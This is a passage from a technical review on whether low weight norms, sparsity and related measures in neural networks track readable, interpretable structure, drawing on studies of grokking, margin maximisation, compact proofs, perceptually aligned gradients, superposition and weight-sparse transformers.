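These results support a link between low norm and general solutions, but the link to readability is indirect. The general circuit is more efficient because one rule covers many examples, whether or not a person can recognise the rule. The theory also relies on a clear gap in efficiency between the memorising and general circuits, but Varma and colleagues expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies.

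### Why a limit on the norm selects single frequencies

Efficiency explains why a general solution might win, but not why the solution consists of sines and cosines. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, proved that maximising the margin under a norm limit forces this structure in a simplified network. The network has one hidden layer, and each unit squares its input instead of applying a ReLU. For the pair (a, b), one unit adds

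(u_a + v_b)² · w_c

to the score of answer c, where u and v hold its incoming weights for the two numbers and w holds its outgoing weights. Morwani and colleagues take the Euclidean length of all the weights belonging to each unit, cube these lengths, add them up and take the cube root. Among all networks with a given value of this norm, they look for the ones with the largest margin on the worst pair.

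Let p be the modulus, which is an odd prime, and suppose that the network has at least 4(p − 1) units. In every network with the largest possible margin:

- each active unit's weights u, v and w are cosine waves of the same frequency
- each of the (p − 1)/2 possible frequencies appears in at least one unit.

For p = 113, this requires at least 448 units and gives 56 frequencies.

The proof starts with an easier quantity, the correct answer's score minus the mean score of the wrong answers, averaged over all pairs. One unit's contribution is proportional to a sum over frequencies. If the phases are aligned, each term in the sum is the product of that frequency's amplitudes in u, v and w. The norm limits the sum of the squared amplitudes, so the contribution is largest when the unit uses a single frequency. Spreading a unit's weights equally over K frequencies divides each amplitude by √K and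 each product by K^(3/2). There are K products, so their total is lower by a factor of √K. With five frequencies, the unit contributes 45% as much as it would with one.

Morwani and colleagues then combine single-frequency units into a network where every pair has the same margin and all wrong answers have equal scores. The worst-case margin in this network equals the average margin, so it is the largest possible. They also construct a network whose weights are spread over many frequencies, which fits every pair but has a smaller margin.

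The norm in this theorem is the same for the two layers at the start of this section, because every unit's weights, including the outgoing one, have length 1.41 in both. The preference for single frequencies therefore comes from the norm, the task and the squared activation together. The proof also needs the norm to cube the length of each unit's weights, which is unusual. A unit's output grows with the cube of its weights, so replacing one unit with two smaller ones with the same total output doesn't change the norm. Under ordinary weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights, the penalty would be about 26% higher for two equal units than for the single one.

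The same method applies to parity tasks, where the label depends only on the product of k of the inputs, each +1 or −1. If the activation function raises its input to the power k and the network has enough units, every active unit in a maximum-margin network has weights of equal magnitude on those k inputs and zero weight on the rest. Morwani and colleagues trained such a network with ten inputs and k = 4, and found this structure.

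The theorem for modular addition assumes that the network trains on all p² pairs, so it doesn't explain why a network trained on 30% of them gets the rest right. It also doesn't prove that gradient descent reaches the maximum margin, although trained networks came close in the experiments. In a ReLU network with ordinary weight decay, the strongest frequency typically accounted for about 90% of the power in a unit's input weights, compared with almost exactly 100% in the theorem's setting. The transformer studied by Nanda and colleagues used only five frequencies, whereas the theorem requires all 56. The theorem therefore explains the single-frequency units better than it explains the whole circuit.

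### Minimum norm and the shortest formula

Mingard (2025), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, studies an artificial network in which the smallest possible norm exactly matches the length of a readable description. The network's inputs are bits, and its first-layer weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Each active hidden unit checks one logical clause. For example, the unit for "x₁ and not x₂" computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is 1 if x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and 0 otherwise. The output indicates whether at least one clause is true, or the negation of this.

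Each such network corresponds to a formula in disjunctive normal form, meaning "and" clauses joined by "or". Each nonzero weight in the first layer represents one mention of an input in the formula. Since these weights are all 1 or −1, the sum of their squares, which is the layer's squared norm, equals the number of mentions. The smallest squared first-layer norm among networks that represent a given function is therefore the number of mentions in the function's shortest formula. Restricting the weights to −1, 0 and 1 also rules out the rotated layer in the opening example.

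Mingard trained networks with 128 hidden units on functions of seven bits, using between 16 and 96 of the 128 possible inputs. Gradient descent doesn't apply directly to weights with only three allowed values, so the main method was to propose random changes and accept them with a probability that depended on the error and the norm. With weight decay, a network learned the parity of four bits with 100% accuracy on new inputs. Its weights matched the shortest formula, which has eight clauses of four inputs each. Without weight decay, the network moved towards a simple representation but did not reach the minimal one.

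Weight decay helped less with parities of more than four bits. The parity of all seven bits is easy to state in words, but its shortest formula has 64 clauses, in which inputs appear 448 times. For this function, accuracy on new inputs got worse as the training set grew. A low norm therefore favours functions that are short in one particular notation, which may not be the ones a person finds simplest. The result is also limited to discrete networks with few inputs, and Mingard notes that the training methods don't capture everything about ordinary gradient descent.

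### Readable structure with a rising norm

In other networks, grokking occurs while the weight norm rises. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) observed this in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, where they trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay. Ever-growing class scores could explain the larger weights if the network had been trained with cross-entropy, but it minimised the squared error, which sets a target size for the outputs.

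Kumar and colleagues propose that the delay in generalisation occurs when a network starts in lazy training and learns features only later. They illustrate this with a task where the label depends on the square of the input's component along one fixed direction. If the input has D coordinates, a lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to generalise, while a network that learns features needs only about D. For D = 100, that is about 10,000 examples compared with 100, ignoring constants. With an intermediate number of examples, lazy training reduces the training error but generalises poorly. As features develop, the units' incoming weights line up with the relevant direction and the test error falls. A person can describe and test for this alignment, which appears while the weight norm is rising.

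A factor α that multiplies the network's output controls the delay. If α is large, small changes in the weights can fit the labels, so the network stays lazy for longer. Reducing α removes the delay, and changing α alone eliminated grokking in the transformer architecture used by Nanda and colleagues. Large initial weights had earlier seemed to cause grokking. Kumar and colleagues argue that they matter because they make training lazy, which a large α can also do without changing the weights.

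This explanation is also a reason to doubt that distance from initialisation indicates structure, because the solution with learned features may well be further from the starting weights than the lazy solution.

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) connects the two explanations. It describes how training quickly reaches the lazy solution, then drifts slowly through solutions that fit the training data, towards smaller norm and the feature-learning solution. Weight decay can start or speed up this transition. This account fits the falling norms in the networks Nanda and colleagues studied, but a falling norm can't be driving the transition in networks whose norm rises.

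Later work has not settled how much the norm contributes. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that some sudden changes in generalisation coincide with rapid increases in weight norm, but describes the causal relationship as unclear. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents grokking as a competition between memorising and general circuits under weight decay. It also reports that changing the initial norm can induce or eliminate grokking, which is also compatible with the lazy-training explanation.

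### From a circuit to a proved accuracy bound

Readable structure can be used to prove a bound. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention layer and no ReLU units. Their average accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs is 99.92%.

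The networks solve the task by giving much more attention to larger numbers and copying the numbers they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number's value multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. Gross and colleagues used this description to write programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. A mathematical argument shows that this minimum is valid for any network of this form, and running the program on a particular network completes the proof for that network. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by counting its arithmetic operations.

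| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion (2⁴⁷) | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 34 million (2²⁵) | 95.31% |
| Use more of the circuit to avoid checking all triples | 2 million (2²¹) | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining terms | 2 million (2²¹) | 34.9% |
| Approximate the direct path with a crude error limit | 2 million (2²¹) | 0.0003% |

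The second proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the network is correct on certain simpler inputs made from the same numbers, it must also be correct on the original input. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

The third proof cuts the length by another factor of 16 but lowers the guarantee to 70.2%. That is still informative, because always answering 63 would be correct only about 6% of the time. The proof in the last row approximates the direct path, which carries the final number straight to the output without attention. The approximation has the right general form, but the crude limit on its error makes the bound vacuous.

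Some of the shorter proofs treat attention as depending on a single direction, the size of the number being attended to. This is a good approximation because the largest singular value of the relevant matrix is about 7,800 and the next is about 13. These proofs must still assume the worst case for the remaining part. Networks that fit the single-direction description more closely had tighter bounds, even for proofs of the same length. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, closeness of fit explained 41% of the variation in the bounds.

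Unlike norm-based generalisation bounds, these guarantees apply to one trained network and a fully specified distribution of inputs, so they need neither a random training sample nor a limit on the generalisation gap. Specifying the distribution is practical when the input is four numbers between 0 and 63, but nobody has a complete description of the photographs a classifier might receive.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to evaluate causal accounts of a network's mechanism, whatever method produced them. A more accurate account should give a tighter bound, and a simpler one should give a shorter proof. The paper lists Wu et al. (2024) and Jaburi et al. (2025) as using this approach.

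As with the product of spectral norms, a major obstacle is that worst-case assumptions make the bound too loose. The attention matrix is a product of four smaller matrices. Approximating each one separately leaves four small errors, and assuming that they combine in the worst possible way gives a limit orders of magnitude above the actual error, which makes the accuracy bound vacuous. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers. They suggest replacing worst-case limits with estimates of the typical case, which would not be strict guarantees.

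## Norms and readable structure in image and language models

The networks in the previous section were small enough for researchers to work out almost completely. For larger ones, researchers could test the link between norms and readable structure directly by training many networks, computing a norm for each, and comparing it with a measure of how well people understand the network's parts. It is unclear whether anyone has done this with spectral norms, the path norm or the NTK radius. The large ranking studies, including the one by Jiang and colleagues, compared norms with the generalisation gap. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) studies the path norm and the product of spectral norms, but again as possible explanations of generalisation.

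*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) made a related comparison for single units. Researchers often visualise what a unit responds to by adjusting an image step by step along the unit's gradient to raise its response. If the unit is linear, the gradient points in the same direction at every step. The paper measured how much the gradient turned for many units, and compared this with human interpretability scores that Zimmermann and colleagues had collected. Units whose gradients turned less over the first steps tended to have higher scores, with a rank correlation of −0.36, but the correlation was weaker over all 512 steps. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 makes its gradient longer without turning it, so this is not a result about norms.

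Most of the other evidence is indirect, and each study counts something different as readable.

### Gradients that look meaningful

The gradient of a class score with respect to the input pixels gives the direction in which a small change to the image raises the score fastest. For an ordinary classifier, this gradient often looks like noise when displayed as an image. In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues noticed that the gradients of adversarially trained classifiers were much closer to what people see as important in the image. Other researchers named these perceptually aligned gradients and found that following them step by step could produce crude images of a chosen class.

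Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation based on the data manifold, the curved surface on which realistic images are assumed to lie. Small changes along the surface turn one realistic image into another, and changes perpendicular to it add something no real image contains. Split the gradient g into a part along the surface and a part g_off perpendicular to it. For small random noise of equal size in every coordinate, the average squared change in the score is proportional to ‖g‖². If only the perpendicular part of the noise is kept, it is proportional to ‖g_off‖². The ratio

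‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

therefore measures two things at once. It is the share of the network's sensitivity that comes from unrealistic changes, and the share of the gradient that points away from realistic images.

If the gradient is (3, 4) and the surface runs along the first coordinate, then 16/25, or 64%, of the gradient's squared length points off the surface. Reducing the second entry to 1 lowers this share to 10%. Halving both entries after that halves the slope but leaves the share at 10%. A Lipschitz constant limits the gradient's length but not its direction, which the picture depends on.

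Weight decay can still affect the direction. In linear regression, it makes the weight vector a combination of the training inputs, for the same reason as the shortest movement in the neural tangent kernel section. A linear function's gradient is its weight vector, so the gradient lies in the span of the training inputs. Srinivas and colleagues argue that penalising the gradient of a deep network has a similar effect. The network needs some slope along the data surface to separate the classes, but its slope in other directions can shrink without increasing the training loss. They do not prove this for deep networks.

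To test the idea, they trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including a gradient penalty, randomised smoothing and adversarial training, each at many strengths. They estimated the data surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. As the robustness term grew, sensitivity to perpendicular noise fell steadily while sensitivity along the surface stayed roughly constant. When the term grew stronger still, the networks became insensitive to realistic changes too, and accuracy dropped sharply.

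The readability measure uses an automatic similarity score, designed to match human judgements, instead of human raters. It compares the classifier's gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model, a type of image generator, would move the image to make it more realistic. The similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate strength and then fell. A steadily shrinking Lipschitz constant could not track this rise and fall, since a network that ignores its input has a constant of zero and no gradient to read.

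### Saliency maps from 1-Lipschitz networks

A saliency map shows the size of the input gradient at each pixel. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, compared the maps of ordinary classifiers with those of similar networks built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. They also trained the constrained networks with a different loss, which for two classes rewards a large difference between the classes' average scores and penalises small margins.

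Under the Lipschitz limit, minimising this loss is linked to optimal transport, the problem of moving one class of images onto the other over the lowest total distance. Serrurier and colleagues prove that at the exact optimum, the gradient at an image points along the line to the image it is matched with in the other class. If the classes are far enough apart for the chosen margin, moving the image along the gradient by a distance equal to the size of its score reaches the nearest point on the decision boundary. The most efficient attack therefore also moves the image towards one in the other class. In their experiments with face pictures, following the gradient produced visible changes such as a closed mouth. The results were less clear for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

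The table gives two automatic scores for the saliency maps. Fidelity is the correlation between the total importance a map gives to a set of pixels and the fall in the class score when random values replace those pixels. Instability measures how much the ranking of pixels changes between nearby images, and lower values are better.

| Dataset | Fidelity, 1-Lipschitz | Fidelity, ordinary | Instability, 1-Lipschitz | Instability, ordinary |
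|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.156 | −0.001 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| Faces (moustache label) | 0.244 | 0.052 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet | 0.240 | 0.004 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

The constrained networks did better in every row, though only slightly in fidelity for cats and dogs. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 75% to 67%, or to 70% with twice as many weights.

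Serrurier and colleagues also compared the networks' maps with the ClickMe dataset, in which people marked the parts of about 200,000 ImageNet pictures that mattered for recognising the object. The maps of the 1-Lipschitz networks matched these marks better than the maps of more than 100 other networks, including a ResNet-50 trained specifically to match them.

As with the certified accuracies in the section on robustness experiments, it isn't clear how much of this is due to the norm. The constrained networks all have the same Lipschitz limit, and they also have a different loss, a different activation function and no batch normalisation.

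A readable gradient also does not show how the network computes its output. From one gradient, Serrurier and colleagues infer that their network recognises a cat mainly from the colour of its eyes and the size of its nose. The gradient does not show which units detect these features or how later layers combine them. It depends only on the function the network computes, and many different sets of weights compute the same function. For example, suppose one layer passes its outputs to the next without an activation function in between. Rotating these outputs and undoing the rotation in the next layer's weights leaves every gradient unchanged, but the rotation can turn units that each track one quantity into units that mix several, as in the example that opened the previous section.

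### Robust features of the tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel offers a way to divide a learned function into parts. In the wide limit with squared error, training produces a function that is a sum of one term for each eigenvector vᵢ of the kernel matrix H:

fᵢ(x) = (vᵢ·y / λᵢ) · Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) · vᵢⱼ,

where λᵢ is the eigenvalue, y the vector of labels, K the kernel and vᵢⱼ the entry of vᵢ for training example j. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, call these terms features and test each one as a classifier. In a two-class task, a feature is useful if its sign matches the label more often than guessing would. It is robust if some of that accuracy survives an attack on the feature.

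Tsilivis and Kempe computed the features for kernels of several fully connected and convolutional architectures, on MNIST and on the cars and airplanes in CIFAR-10. Features with large eigenvalues tended to be robust, and the first few looked similar across architectures. In plots of these features' gradients for a picture of a car, the fourth feature seemed to represent the dominant colour and the fifth horizontal edges. Many features with smaller eigenvalues were useful but not robust, and their gradients looked random. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) later proved that the features with the largest eigenvalues are more robust.

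This result is more closely related to one of the three norms than the other results are. Labels have a small NTK radius if they lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues (see the section on the neural tangent kernel). Such labels therefore depend mostly on the features that Tsilivis and Kempe found to be robust and visually simple.

The evidence for readability is the researchers' own inspection of a few pictures. A kernel feature is a function that depends on all the weights at once, so one cannot find and test it as a part of the network. Classifiers built only from the robust features could not achieve both worthwhile accuracy and robustness.

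A network has to change its kernel to resist attacks. Tsilivis and Kempe tracked the kernels of convolutional networks during ordinary and adversarial training. Under adversarial training, the kernel changed direction further and faster, then settled early, with more of its size in the top 20 eigenvalues. Under ordinary training, it kept growing until its norm was orders of magnitude larger. Such growth would make it harder to compare trained networks by NTK radius, because multiplying the whole kernel by 100 divides the radius for the same labels by 10, even if the features stay the same.

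### Superposition

Many units in trained networks respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of a wheel, that the layer represents as a direction in its output space.

Suppose feature i has activation aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1. The layer's output is then the sum of all aᵢvᵢ. Reading off feature j by taking the inner product with vⱼ gives

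aⱼ + Σ aᵢ · (vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over all i other than j.

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small if only a few features are active at a time, but an adversary can activate many of them together. For example, suppose 100 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.05, and the adversary can change each activation by at most 0.1. Changing feature j alone can raise the reading by up to 0.1, and changing the others as well can raise it by up to another 0.5.

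If a network represents M features as directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the squared spectral norm of the matrix that holds them is at least M/d. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the spectral norm is at least √5, or about 2.24, compared with 1 for 20 features at right angles. A low spectral norm would therefore rule out heavy superposition if every direction had length 1, but real networks can shrink all the directions in one layer and enlarge the weights applied to them in the next.

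Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructs them with the same weights. Because the weights are shared, the vectors for learned features have lengths close to 1. The paper measures superposition by dividing the squared Frobenius norm of the weight matrix by the number of dimensions. This is roughly the number of features per dimension, so in this special case a norm describes part of the network's structure.

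Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such networks on data with different shares of active features. Sparser data produced more superposition and greater vulnerability to input changes of one tenth of the average input length. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that vulnerability rises more than threefold as superposition forms. Vulnerability dropped at the point where the features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training then reduced the number of features per dimension, and the resulting networks had overlaps about half as large on average. Some of these networks were more robust than their amount of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as the amount, and a single norm would not measure the arrangement.

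For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, they could vary only robustness. They measured superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's outputs from a small number of active features. The layer outputs of adversarially trained networks were easier to rebuild, which they interpret as less superposition. But they can't show that reducing superposition would make a real network robust. They also cite a 2019 finding by Engstrom and colleagues that adversarially trained networks have more units that match concepts people understand.

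Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the most effective attack on a small linear classifier with a layer that has fewer dimensions than there are classes. They compared it with attacks found by ordinary gradient search. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the agreement was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Attacks also transferred more often between networks whose features were arranged alike, with success rates rising from 5% to 98%.

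The formula for the best attack holds for any linear network, with or without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* makes the related point that an attack formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues regard superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

Similar patterns of attack appeared in vision transformers, which are image classifiers built on attention, after a narrow layer was added before the output. In a version trained without that layer, weight decay alone reduced the number of dimensions the network used enough to produce superposition and the vulnerability that goes with it. A small norm is therefore not a reliable sign of readable structure. Low rank can tighten the spectral bounds, but it also leaves fewer dimensions for the features to share.

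### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent this kind of mixing by limiting the connections between units. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually lowered the number of nonzero weights allowed, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations nonzero at each point where they applied a limit.

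To measure readability, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that still reached a loss of 0.15. They fixed every unit or channel outside the circuit at its average activation, so that it carried no information about the particular input. They measured a circuit's size by its number of edges, the nonzero weights that connect its parts.

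The reported circuit size is the geometric mean over the tasks, which keeps a few large circuits from dominating. For example, circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100 but an ordinary average of 505. In the main comparison, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss on the training text. Removing a circuit severely damaged the full model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

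A small circuit could still be hard to understand, so the researchers also examined three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One unit detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head later finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. In the more complex circuits, some concepts were still spread over several units that were also used for other tasks.

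Making a model of a given total size sparser makes its circuits smaller but raises the loss. Widening the model improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors handle scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

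They also made a first attempt to apply the method to an existing model. They trained a sparse model alongside it, with linear maps that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the "quotation type" channel in the sparse model and translated the change to the existing model, the existing model became much more likely to choose the other quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

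The number of nonzero weights differs from all three norms. A layer with a single weight of 1,000 has a count of 1 and a spectral norm of 1,000. A 1,000 × 1,000 layer whose weights are all 0.001 has a count of a million and a spectral norm of 1. Rescaling a hidden unit changes neither the count nor the path norm. Rotating a layer does change the count, because rotation usually turns zeros into nonzero weights. The success of these models is therefore evidence for limiting the number of connections, not the size of the weights.

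*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests explanations of individual weights in one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, in a matched pair of sparse and ordinary models trained on simple stories, and in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed its tests, far more than in the ordinary models.

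Readable structure did not make the models robust. Gao and colleagues studied a circuit that determines whether a model closes a nested list with one bracket or two. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so they predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. Long lists did cause mistakes, and the same attack worked on ordinary models of similar ability.

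### Measuring the length of a description

Parameter decomposition starts from a trained network and doesn't require its weights to be sparse. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun and colleagues propose finding the shortest description of a network's mechanisms. According to Gao and colleagues, the method splits the weights into a sum of simple components and is designed to make only a few of them responsible for the output on any given input.

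The rotated layer from the previous section, in which both units mix the two inputs, shows why this might help. Its weight matrix is the sum of two simple matrices, one holding the weights from the first input and the other holding the weights from the second. If only one input is active at a time, only the matrix for that input matters. The description is then as short as it is for the unrotated layer, although the rotated layer has twice as many nonzero weights.

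Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy problems involving superposition, compressed computation and a representation spread over several layers. They list the amount of computation it needs and its sensitivity to settings among the issues still to solve. The method is therefore more a proposal for what to measure than a practical tool for large networks.

### What a measure of readable structure would need

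A measure of readable structure should stay the same under changes that don't affect the mechanism, such as rescaling a hidden unit. The path norm meets this requirement, but the product of spectral norms does not. The measure should also change when a network spreads one mechanism over many parts, but the spectral and Frobenius norms can fail to reflect this. Counting connections between units detects such spreading, but can miss a simple mechanism that doesn't line up with the units. Parameter decomposition is meant to avoid this problem by searching for the components.

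The amount of structure also has to be judged against what the network can do, because a network that has learned nothing could have a very short description. Gao and colleagues therefore require every circuit to reach the same loss, and the work on compact proofs in the previous section compares a proof's length with the accuracy it guarantees. Both methods also test the description against the network's behaviour, whereas a picture can look convincing without such a test.

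A measure like this would make the missing comparison possible. Gao and colleagues have released the weights and pruned circuits of their sparse models, so one could compute the layers' spectral norms and compare them with circuit size. The path norm would first need a new definition that covers attention. The models compared should have similar loss and the same number of nonzero weights. Otherwise a norm could appear to predict readability only because it tracks sparsity, much as some norms in the ranking studies mainly tracked depth.
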